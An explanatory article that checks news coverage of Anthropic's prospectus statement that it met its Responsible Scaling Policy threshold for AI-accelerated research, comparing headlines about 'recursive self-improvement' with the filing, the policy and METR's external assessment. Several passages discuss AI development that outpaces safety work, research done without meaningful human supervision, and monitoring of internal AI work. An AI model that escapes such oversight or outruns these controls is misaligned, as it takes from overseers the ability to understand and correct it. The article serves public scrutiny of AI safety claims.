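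Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. An obvious change would be to require human approval for certain decisions, such as starting to train a new model or giving AI agents more computing power. In the example of the overnight experiments, this rule would achieve little unless the approver could also check the work. Hunt noted that Anthropic did not say when any update would come.

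Hunt and IT之家 both wrote before the second amendment on 10 November, so their articles cannot show whether Anthropic kept its statements about supervision and a possible policy change in that version. Anthropic had not published a revised policy by 2 December, a month after it told investors it was considering one.

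## Did the filing say that Anthropic was close to recursive self-improvement, or had achieved it?

In the passages that reporters quoted from the three versions of the filing, Anthropic did not say that it was close to recursive self-improvement or had achieved it. It said on 2 November that it might soon meet a threshold for faster AI progress, and on 10 November that it had done so. It mentioned a Claude that could design its own successors only as something that might one day be possible. A journalist could draw either conclusion from these statements only by treating the threshold as another name for recursive self-improvement, as TechCrunch, an American technology news site, did on the day of the filing's first amendment.

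### TechCrunch's report of 2 November

*Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* ("Anthropic has come very close to creating self-built AI") (Сизов, 2026) appears to be a full Ukrainian translation of TechCrunch's report. The Chinese article by IT之家 matches the Ukrainian text almost paragraph by paragraph, so what they share probably comes from TechCrunch.

In its opening, TechCrunch wrote that Anthropic appeared to be warning that it was on the verge of creating a model capable of recursive self-improvement. Both translations keep "appeared". The word expresses doubt about what Anthropic meant, but the opening omits Anthropic's own doubt about what would happen, which Anthropic expressed with the "may" in "may imminently meet".

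TechCrunch defined recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI becomes so good at training itself that its capabilities accelerate sharply. This definition is about speed and is fairly close to what Anthropic's threshold measures. TechCrunch then wrote that Anthropic might soon meet its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's definition of that term, from June, was about a system that designs its successor without people. Anthropic expected to meet a different definition, the one its policy gives for dramatically accelerated progress.

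The rest of the report gave readers most of what they needed to correct the opening. TechCrunch quoted the whole passage on acceleration, with the main additions in bold, including the sentence about not having designated any current model. It also quoted the passage about keeping people in control and the passage containing the phrase "recursive self-improvement". It mentioned sceptics who regard a prospectus as partly marketing.

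However, TechCrunch described those sceptics as doubting claims about a model so powerful that it could create itself. This differs from the definition near the top of the article, because capabilities could accelerate sharply while people still ran the research, but the article switched meanings without telling readers. It ended by suggesting that if Anthropic thinks recursive self-improvement is near, perhaps people should believe it and act accordingly, possibly through regulation.

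The best argument for TechCrunch's reading is that Anthropic had already written in July that it intended the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". A reporter who knew this could reasonably say that the dry language in the prospectus was about recursive self-improvement. But the onset can come long before the end. TechCrunch could have written that Anthropic might soon reach what it considers the start of recursive self-improvement. Instead it wrote that Anthropic was on the verge of a model "capable of" it, which sounds much more like the end.

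### "Dangerously close"

Developpez.com made a stronger claim in its headline, which begins *Anthropic met en garde que son IA Claude est dangereusement proche* ("Anthropic warns that its AI Claude is dangerously close"). The rest of the headline says Claude is close to "la capacité RSI" ("RSI capability"), at which an AI is "capable de s'auto-améliorer et de s'auto-construire" ("able to improve itself and build itself"). It ends with "un chemin plus rapide vers l'AGI, mais incontrôlable" ("a faster path to AGI, but an uncontrollable one"). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

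The Developpez.com article opens by saying that Anthropic had dropped "une véritable bombe" ("a real bombshell") in its latest financial documents. This suggests that the site was working from the 2 November amendment, which was mainly a financial update. The article's first claim about the technology is that Anthropic warns it is getting dangerously close to creating an AI that can build itself.

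The headline describes Claude as close to recursive self-improvement, so a reader might think that the chatbot they already use can almost build itself. The opening describes Anthropic as close instead, which is nearer to the prospectus, where Anthropic based its statement on future models and explicitly not on its current ones.

#### How close was Anthropic?

Anthropic said it might be close to a threshold. The paragraph on acceleration did not say how far that threshold was from recursive self-improvement, so readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic was close to recursive self-improvement itself.

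Anthropic could meet the threshold well before achieving recursive self-improvement, as soon as it expected AI to double the rate of progress. The doubling would still have to happen. Claude would then have to take over the research that people still did, including choosing what to work on, and do it without supervision. Each of these steps could take months or years, or fail.

Anthropic's leaders had made statements elsewhere that are better evidence for "close." In May, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who later co-wrote the June essay, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. When Anthropic filed the first amendment, that date was about 26 months away. Two years seems close for a technology that could change so much, though Clark's figure left a chance of up to 40% that it would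 take longer. Training a successor may also be easier than designing one, if people still decide what to build.

Other companies were saying similar things. In September, the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that leading AI labs considered the scenario near. Fortune ran the same report as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), and its headline quoted a physics professor calling full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

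Developpez.com could therefore have accurately written, citing Clark, that people at Anthropic thought recursive self-improvement might be close. But that was not news in November, and it did not come from the prospectus. The news in the prospectus was that Anthropic might be about to meet a threshold.

Other French journalists kept to that news on 3 November. Imperatrice (2026) wrote on the technology site Numerama that Anthropic's future models could soon speed up the development of their successors considerably, and that the company doesn't always detect such accelerations in time. The title, *Anthropic pense approcher d'un tournant majeur dans l'IA* ("Anthropic thinks it is approaching a major turning point in AI"), is vague about the turning point, but the summary gets the subject (future models), the event (faster development) and the degree of certainty ("could") right.

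On Clubic, another technology site, Guyot (2026) called the disclosure a "troubling" warning in *Avant son entrée en Bourse, le créateur de Claude*. This is also a judgement, but it describes the warning, not how near the technology was. Guyot explained that AI could speed up its own evolution by helping researchers build new models, and that this loop might advance faster than the methods for controlling it.

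Developpez.com used more exact language in a later article. The headline of *L'automatisation du développement de l'IA par Anthropic inquiète les chercheurs* ("Anthropic's automation of AI development worries researchers") mentions the company's "propre seuil d'alerte en matière d'accélération de l'IA" ("own alert threshold for AI acceleration"). This describes the threshold correctly and would have worked in the first headline too.

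#### Was it dangerous?

The prospectus supports the word "dangerously" better than the word "close". Anthropic wrote that using AI to build more capable AI could create major safety risks, especially if it greatly sped up progress. The company explained that speed is a problem because its models' abilities might improve faster than it could develop, test and introduce safety measures.

For example, suppose Anthropic finishes a better model every six months, and needs four months to study each one and build protections against its new abilities. That leaves two months to spare. If AI cuts the time between models to three months and the safety work still takes four, each new model will be ready a month before the protections for the previous one. AI might speed up the safety work too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

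This danger comes from the pace of development, so it would exist even if people still directed all of the research. Developpez.com instead applied "dangerously" to the approach of an AI that builds itself. Anthropic had warned about that too, most directly when it wrote in its June essay that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Anthropic also thought that AI able to build itself could bring "enormous good" in science and healthcare, but Developpez.com left this out of its headline. TechCrunch was more balanced on this point and reported that Anthropic saw both promise and danger.

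Developpez.com presented "dangerously" as Anthropic's own assessment by writing "met en garde" ("warns"). One could also defend the word as a correction to Anthropic's tone, but it would then be the journalist's assessment. Mowshowitz concluded from the October version that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and noted that it mentioned existential risks, such as human extinction, only briefly. If that is right, a journalist who copied Anthropic's tone would have understated the danger.

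Developpez.com's description of the path itself as "uncontrollable" is harder to defend. Anthropic warned about what could happen if people stopped supervising the work properly, and it was considering a policy change to keep them in charge. Anthropic also did not mention AGI in the passages that TechCrunch quoted.

### "May have achieved"

NewsBytes reportedly wrote that Anthropic "may have achieved" recursive self-improvement. That wording differs from the prospectus in tense, object or certainty, depending on the version.

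| Version | What Anthropic wrote | How "may have achieved recursive self-improvement" differs |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice an acceleration only afterwards | An acceleration becomes a self-improving AI |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | A possible future event becomes a possible past one, and the threshold becomes recursive self-improvement |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold | A definite statement about the threshold becomes an uncertain one about recursive self-improvement |

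The object is wrong in every row. Perhaps the phrase sounds plausible because it combines the "may" Anthropic wrote on 2 November with the completed event it reported on 10 November. Anthropic's statements about the threshold never combined the two, but went from "may meet" to "have met".

"May" also protects a writer less than it seems to. Almost anything may have happened, so readers assume that a journalist who writes "may have" has some reason to think it did. Anthropic's statements gave little reason to think it had already built an AI that could design its successor alone. The day before the determination, it wrote that it did not consider its newest model to have met even the AI research threshold. Its decision was a reason to expect faster progress, which could make such an AI arrive sooner, but it was not evidence that one already existed.

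The best case for NewsBytes starts from two of Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past, and it said it regarded its threshold as marking the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If the onset is an acceleration, and Anthropic tends to notice accelerations late, then the onset may already have happened. This reasonable argument would support the wording "may have begun".

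It doesn't support "may have achieved" in Anthropic's own sense of the term. A company can miss a gradual change in the speed of its research, because the evidence takes months to build up. It would be much harder to miss an AI designing and training a new model, since training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power that somebody has to pay for and allocate. Huamani reported that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August. Its staff could easily lose track of some of that work, but they would presumably notice if the agents had trained a new Claude model.

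### Four meanings of recursive self-improvement

The headlines disagree in large part because their writers meant different things by recursive self-improvement. The possible meanings range roughly from AI that helps people do research to AI that replaces them. The table shows how well each description would fit under each meaning.

| Meaning | Where Anthropic stood | "Close" | "May have achieved" |
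|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI helps with research | It did about 90% of its research and development in collaboration with Claude | Too weak, as it had already happened | Too weak |
| 2. AI leads tasks under supervision | Claude led 26% of the work in August | Too weak for some tasks, fair for the work as a whole | Too weak for some tasks, wrong for the work as a whole |
| 3. AI measurably speeds up progress | Anthropic said AI was already accelerating its research, and expected more | Fair on 2 November, if the speed-up has to be dramatic | Fair after 10 November |
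| 4. AI builds its successor alone | "Not there yet" in June, and still "if and when" in November | Fits Clark's forecast, but Anthropic did not say it in the threshold paragraph | Unsupported |

Anthropic's June definition, an AI that builds its successor alone, is the strictest of these. Huamani used almost the same definition for the Associated Press.

The figures for collaborating and leading come from Anthropic's September announcement. Anthropic used "collaboration" to mean that Claude did large pieces of work under close human direction, a smaller role than leading it. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the 90% for collaboration must include at least some of the work that Claude led.

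#### Where each outlet stood on the ladder

All three descriptions are most accurate if recursive self-improvement means that AI dramatically speeds up progress. TechCrunch defined the term roughly this way, and by that definition its opening was only a little too confident.

Developpez.com's headline has less support because it described an AI able to build itself. By that definition, the claim of being "close" depends on forecasts like Clark's.

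A reader who saw only the words "may have achieved recursive self-improvement" could not tell which meaning NewsBytes intended. If NewsBytes meant AI that helps with research, "may" was far too cautious, because Anthropic had been saying for months that Claude did this. AI that builds its successor alone would be major news, but Anthropic's statements would not support that reading.

#### Can the lower rungs show how far away the top one is?

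According to Huamani, Anthropic argued in September that publishing figures like these could help people understand how close the leading labs were to recursive self-improvement.

If the share of work that Claude led kept growing as quickly as it did between February and August, it would reach 100% around January 2028, about 17 months after August and almost a year before the date in Clark's prediction.

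But a straight-line projection is probably unreliable. Anthropic presumably handed over the easiest tasks first, so the rest could take longer, though better models might take over work faster than before. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising everything and giving Claude its instructions, so Claude would not be building its successor alone.

The steps on the ladder also don't have to happen in order. Most of them describe how people and AI divide the work, but faster progress is a result of the work. Progress could speed up a lot while Claude only helped, and Claude could lead most tasks without speeding up progress if the experiments still had to wait for chips.

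### The case for a loose definition

A writer who uses the term loosely can point out that "recursive" refers to a feedback loop in which better AI helps to make better AI, whether or not people are involved. The news site NE Herald quoted such a definition from the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. Under that definition, recursive self-improvement means improving "one's own ability to make self-improvements", with no requirement that people be absent.

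Even the word "self" fits Claude only loosely. When Claude helps with research, it helps make the next model rather than changing itself, so the improvement happens across a series of models.

The loop is also likely to develop gradually. The newsletter writer kenhuangus praised Anthropic's June essay for dividing AI development into engineering, experiments, review, research judgement and organisational bottlenecks, instead of treating recursive self-improvement as a philosophical abstraction. AI can take over these parts one at a time. The essay also refers to "full" recursive self-improvement, which implies that it can be partial. A newspaper that used the term only for the full kind would leave most of this process out of its coverage of recursive self-improvement.

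Finally, some of the main risks depend on speed. Booth's TIME article *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) introduced the subject through AI developers' fear that progress "will soon accelerate violently". If safety work can't keep up, it may not matter much whether people approved each step.

### The case for a strict definition

The loosest definitions of recursive self-improvement cover too much. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and few people would call this recursive self-improvement. In May, Axios applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. By that definition, Anthropic had seen signs of it six months before it amended the prospectus, and the November disclosure would have added little new.

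Readers are also likely to assume the strict meaning, even when a writer intends a loose one. According to the explainer *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published figures on its engineers' productivity. Many people therefore saw the term, which strictly refers to machines that build themselves, in discussions of how much code Claude wrote. A headline saying that a company has "achieved" recursive self-improvement will mislead many of them, whatever definition the article gives later.

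A strict definition is also easier to check. It is hard to agree on whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress, because that requires estimating how fast progress would have been without it. Whether people took part in designing a model is a simpler question, and the company's staff should know the answer.

These arguments favour the strict definition in headlines, where there is no room to explain. But suppose AI agents did all of the research and one person clicked a button to approve each new model. Under the strict definition, Anthropic could still truthfully say it had not achieved recursive self-improvement, because the system would not be fully autonomous. Anthropic's wording of 2 November, about developing models without "meaningful" human supervision or understanding, handles this case better than its June definition, because someone who approves work they cannot follow is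 not meaningfully supervising it.

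## Was an alarm "triggered"?

Gizmodo's headline of 16 November, *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered*, made a smaller claim than NewsBytes did. An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong, so Pearl could report an alarm and still write "RSI isn't happening" just below. "Triggered" fairly describes Anthropic's formal position, since the company had decided that a condition in its safety policy was met, and the policy lists plans beside that condition. But the word also suggests that some event set the alarm off and that Anthropic then had to respond, and there is little support for that in the filing or the policy.

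### Does Anthropic have an alarm?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the condition a "capability threshold", which the company can meet, cross or pass. The word "alarm" does not appear in the policy or in the Anthropic passage that Pearl quoted.

It does use the word "trigger", though. In the row on automated research, Anthropic considers adding earlier thresholds that would "trigger less demanding versions of the mitigations", which implies that the present threshold triggers the full versions. In the change log, Anthropic explains that when it first added a threshold for AI research in 2024, it thought the abilities in question might be an "early warning sign" that AI could soon automate research in other fields. A journalist who described an alarm that triggers precautions therefore added little to Anthropic's own wording.

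Anthropic's threshold is met "if we determine that" the conditions hold, so somebody has to look at the evidence and decide. Under the policy, one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Most people who read "triggered" will instead imagine something like a smoke alarm, which goes off by itself when there is smoke.

A flood warning is a better comparison. Forecasters issue one before any houses flood, based on the river's level and the rain they expect, and they are sometimes wrong. The comparison is still imperfect because forecasters can't control the rain, while Anthropic could make its own forecast wrong by developing its models more slowly.

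"Triggered" also makes it sound as if something had just happened. Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, at about the same time, so a reader might guess that it set off the alarm. But Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, and Zinner adds that, according to the system card, it did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers. The only thing known to have changed between 2 and 10 November is Anthropic's judgement. Pearl explains this well further down, writing that the announcement did not seem to be about any "sudden technological advancement".

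Calling the threshold a recursive self-improvement alarm is easier to defend, because Anthropic wrote in July that it meant the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and people usually want an alarm to go off at the onset of something. However, "Anthropic Says" could make readers think the company had used these words to investors, when it wrote only about accelerated progress in the threshold paragraph. "Anthropic Says It Has Met Its AI Acceleration Threshold" would have been just as short and closer to the filing.

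Gizmodo also supplied a second headline for search engines and social media, "Anthropic's Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered", which leaves out the word "says". In the accompanying summary, Gizmodo states that Anthropic's technology has breached the threshold, and it omits "RSI isn't happening". People who saw only a shared link would probably have missed the most useful correction in Pearl's article.

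### Is it true that "RSI isn't happening"?

The subheading is right if recursive self-improvement means an AI that designs and develops its successor by itself. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that point, and in early November it still used the phrase "if and when" about this kind of AI development.

But Pearl defines recursive self-improvement differently in the first sentence of the article, as the point at which AI technology can improve itself. By that definition, it is much harder to deny that recursive self-improvement is happening. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. A reader who combined Pearl's definition with the subheading would wrongly conclude that AI is not yet helping to improve AI.

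The subheading, "RSI isn't happening", is also too certain because it rules out even the start of recursive self-improvement. If the threshold captures the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic thinks it has met the threshold, then Anthropic thinks the process has begun or expects it to. "Full RSI hasn't happened" would have ruled out only its completion.

The body of the article is more cautious, but about a different event. Pearl asks whether "the singularity" has occurred in some Anthropic office and answers "Probably not." The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve too quickly for people to predict or control what follows. Most people who expect a singularity think recursive self-improvement would cause it, so the singularity should be less likely than recursive self-improvement. Yet the article says without qualification that recursive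 self-improvement isn't happening, while saying only that the singularity probably hasn't happened.

Still, the subheading probably helped more readers than it misled. Many would have taken the headline to mean that Claude had started building itself, and the subheading corrected that straight away.

### Had Anthropic's technology "breached" anything?

Pearl opens by claiming that Anthropic's "technology has breached the 'threshold'" after which the company must take precautions. This is the least accurate sentence in the article. Anthropic wrote that "we", the company, had met the threshold, and that it had not based this on observations of current models. The technology at issue does not exist yet, so it can't have breached the threshold. Later, Pearl writes "If Anthropic's tech really is where it says it is", but Anthropic had told investors where it expected its technology to go.

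Anthropic's own wording makes this an easy mistake. The row in its policy begins with "AI systems that can fully automate" research or dramatically accelerate it, and in the 10 November version of the prospectus Anthropic called the condition a "capability threshold". A capability normally belongs to a system. Anthropic also writes that the threshold is "intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models", yet it declared the threshold met without naming any such model. The clause about doubling the rate of progress, which concerns a trend and not a system, comes later in the row. A reporter who started at the top could easily have concluded that a system had to meet the threshold.

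"Breached" is also a poor choice because readers could easily think that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules, when the policy has no rule against reaching the threshold. Engineers and accountants use the word neutrally for any value that goes over a set level, but it can also mean breaking a rule or contract. It would have suited Anthropic's policy until February 2026 a little better, because reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards could then have broken a promise.

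#### The red line

Xinzhiyuan, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, went further on 3 November, announcing in a headline that AI self-improvement had broken through a red line. The determination was still a week away, so Xinzhiyuan was reporting a possible event as if it had already happened. It also referred to self-improvement instead of the pace of research, and to a red line instead of a threshold.

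The article itself correctly reported that Anthropic had changed its wording. The company's new admission that it had missed an acceleration was newsworthy and may explain the headline's past tense. But Anthropic did not say that this acceleration was large enough to meet the threshold.

In Chinese coverage of the first amendment, Xinzhiyuan reported that AI had crossed the red line, while IT之家 reported that no existing model had.

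A red line is a limit that people promise not to cross, or threaten to punish others for crossing. Anthropic had published plans for what it would do at the threshold, as a company would for a stage it expects to reach, so the determination a week later did not prove Xinzhiyuan right.

### What the quotation shows

The best part of the Gizmodo article is its long quotation from the 10 November filing. Pearl reproduces almost all of the two sentences that matter and links to the 2 November version for comparison. Readers who finish the quotation will see that Anthropic said its decision did not rest on current models, which is enough to correct the article's opening.

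Gizmodo put "we made a determination that we have met this threshold" in bold and left the rest of the sentence, where Anthropic gives its reasons, in ordinary type. This is reasonable because the determination was the news, but a reader who skims the bold text will see a plain statement that Anthropic has met a threshold and miss the part about future models.

Pearl correctly inferred from the words "observe or expect" that Anthropic meant the clause on doubling the rate of progress. The same quotation also refers to "a specified degree" of accelerated progress, which supports this reading because the other way of meeting the threshold, replacing the research staff, specifies a cost but no degree of acceleration.

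Pearl accurately describes the clause as requiring a doubling of the baseline rate of improvement, but leaves out the condition that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The article also omits Anthropic's statement, which Zinner quotes, that it was continuing to assess the underlying data. That statement would have supported Pearl's sceptical conclusion.

### Was the determination "speculation"?

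Pearl concludes that Anthropic had announced "a revised determination", and that it was "being revised based on speculation". "Revised" is slightly wrong. On 2 November Anthropic had said that it might soon meet the threshold. That was not a determination, so there was nothing to revise in the prospectus. "Revised assessment" would have been closer.

The word "speculation" matters more because it leaves out Anthropic's second reason, the overall rate of progress. Pearl supports the word by quoting Anthropic again, but ends the quotation after "future models". The full sentence appears earlier in the article, so Pearl wasn't hiding anything, but a reader who remembers only the conclusion will miss the second reason.

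The omission is most serious if the rate of progress had already nearly doubled by November, because it would then be unfair to call the decision speculative. Four days before the determination, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra based this on the policy and on a public report by METR, whose staff had spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Cotra is a colleague of METR's investigators but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report. If Cotra is right, Anthropic was late to report something already true rather than speculating. Pearl's article came out ten days later and mentions neither Cotra nor METR.

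People outside the company can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts of future models' scores on various measures. Those forecasts seem especially relevant to a decision that rested on future models.

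So the public could not tell whether Anthropic had made a careful forecast or a guess, and Pearl was right to be sceptical. But "forecast" would have been a better word than "speculation". Anthropic said it had internal estimates, and a forecast can be good or bad, whereas "speculation" implies that the evidence is thin, which Pearl had no way of knowing.

### What did Anthropic have to do next?

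Pearl writes that, after the determination, Anthropic "must now" do three things. The table compares them with the plans in Anthropic's policy and the progress Anthropic had reported by 10 November.

| What Anthropic must do, according to Pearl | The plan in the policy | Progress by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Explore ways to achieve "unprecedented levels of security" | Fund and complete ambitious research projects on security | Anthropic said in October that it had broadly achieved its goals |
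| Reach "total awareness of what its models are doing" | Keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems | Unfinished, with a target date of 1 January 2027 |
| Attack its own safeguards so well that bug bounties become "redundant" | Find possible jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together | Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October |

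"Now" is the weakest part of Pearl's account, because Anthropic had already reported achieving, or broadly achieving, two of the three goals.

Pearl's descriptions of the plans are a little loose too. "Total awareness" is too broad, since the plan covers AI development inside Anthropic and not everything Claude does for customers. It also leaves out that Anthropic intends to look for concerning behaviour by its staff and for training data that conflicts with the public document setting out how Claude should behave. Even if Anthropic's own team beat the bug bounty hunters, the hunters would not be redundant, because they might still find weaknesses the team had missed.

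Pearl also left out the plans for alignment assessments and for risk reports with outside review. Readers might have found the outside review most interesting, because someone other than Anthropic would judge the work.

"Must" is harder to assess. The list in the policy begins with "We will", which sounds like a promise, and Anthropic calls it a summary of "commitments" in a footnote. But according to the same footnote, the list should not be taken "as indicating any separate or additional plans", and many of the details are in a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". If the list only summarises plans that Anthropic has made elsewhere, meeting the threshold adds nothing to what the company was already supposed to do.

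#### Rules that could take effect

Some parts of the policy do work like a trigger. For example, Anthropic requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They would see nearly everything and could criticise the report's conclusions as well as its redactions, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days.

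But the determination named no model, so Anthropic could tell investors that it had met the threshold without triggering the strictest review its policy attaches to that threshold. This would probably have surprised Gizmodo's readers.

The closest thing to a red line in the policy is Anthropic's commitment to delay development if necessary when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The commitment covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop" as well as one it already has. If Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of future models, it can't easily deny that such a model is coming, though it could argue that the model is not imminent.

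So the determination may have brought this commitment closer to taking effect. But Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence of its lead, because other companies keep their unreleased models secret.

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and in each one it has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It published the last one in August, so the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic would have had to discuss the threshold in that report even without the alarm.

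Two weeks after Gizmodo's article, Amodei announced a pause on releasing new advanced models. That is much closer to what people would expect a company to do when an alarm goes off, but the plans listed at the threshold do not include a pause.

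## What does evidence outside the filing show about the acceleration?

Anthropic and METR had both published estimates of the acceleration before the determination of 10 November, so journalists could compare the prospectus with other evidence. Most put progress at 1.4 to 2 times its earlier rate, with a lot of uncertainty. They describe people doing research faster with AI's help. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

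### Anthropic's estimate in August

In August, Anthropic released a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models as of 15 July. Zinner quotes the report's finding that leading indicators, which change before the results they predict, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 came from factors other than AI, though it believed its models had since been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing through the coverage date". According to Mowshowitz, it also didn't credit AI with the unusually large jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. The cause matters because a doubling counts under the policy only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

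Anthropic also concluded that its models could not replace its research staff. One of its tests, CoBench, measures how many already solved problems from inside the company a model can trace to their root cause. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could replace the staff would score about 85%. Even that score would not show that a model could replace them, since it could be good at diagnosing old problems and still choose poor experiments.

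Outsiders who judge Anthropic by its released products can underestimate its progress. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, Axios (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2, although the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

Anthropic called a doubling of the rate of progress "a potential early warning". The most acute danger it had in mind was a year in which AI-driven research increased the effective scale of its models by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10 billion. With the policy's example baseline of 9x a year, slightly more than triple the usual rate would reach the bottom of that range, since triple the rate gives 729x (9 × 9 × 9).

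### How far below 2 was it?

METR read both the public and private versions of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

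METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, progress at 1.97 times the usual rate would bring an effective scaleup of about 76x in a year, compared with 81x for a full doubling. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97 but would also be true of 1.1, and the public could not tell which was closer. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

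The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which was probably the most important thing for readers to know. A journalist who had read only the August report would have thought the November disclosure more sudden than it was.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. An article that said METR had found an earlier crossing would have overstated METR's view.

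### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with a broader assessment of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

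Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as making a program run faster, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is a score called the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main analysis, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. On the forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous reader put the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). If so, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, and Anthropic had made roughly as much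 progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

The estimate depends a lot on how METR does the analysis. The table adds two earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Basis for the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September | At least 1.5x |
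| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2x |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so 1.9 is less certain than the interval implies.

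METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The shape of the trend is also disputed. Mowshowitz wrote that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of newer unreleased models make this less likely. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. A one-time jump would matter less for the policy, whose criterion is a trend that seems likely to accelerate further.

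The Associated Press (2026) summarised METR's finding in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development* by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is close to what METR found, and much closer than most of the headlines about recursive self-improvement. But METR's comparison period ended in October 2025, so the faster trend may already have begun by "a year ago". The summary also omits that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks.

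#### What the public could not check

METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed forecasts for future models, estimates of how quickly its methods were improving, and details of what might slow its research down. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

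METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Claude for the work. It disclosed that a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. These are reasons for some caution, but METR's conclusions were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own wording in August, so there is little sign that METR softened them.

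Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The assessment therefore can't show whether safety work was getting a fair share of resources while research sped up.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he confirmed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". His view matters more than most because his role includes interpreting the policy. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

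### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's account in August.

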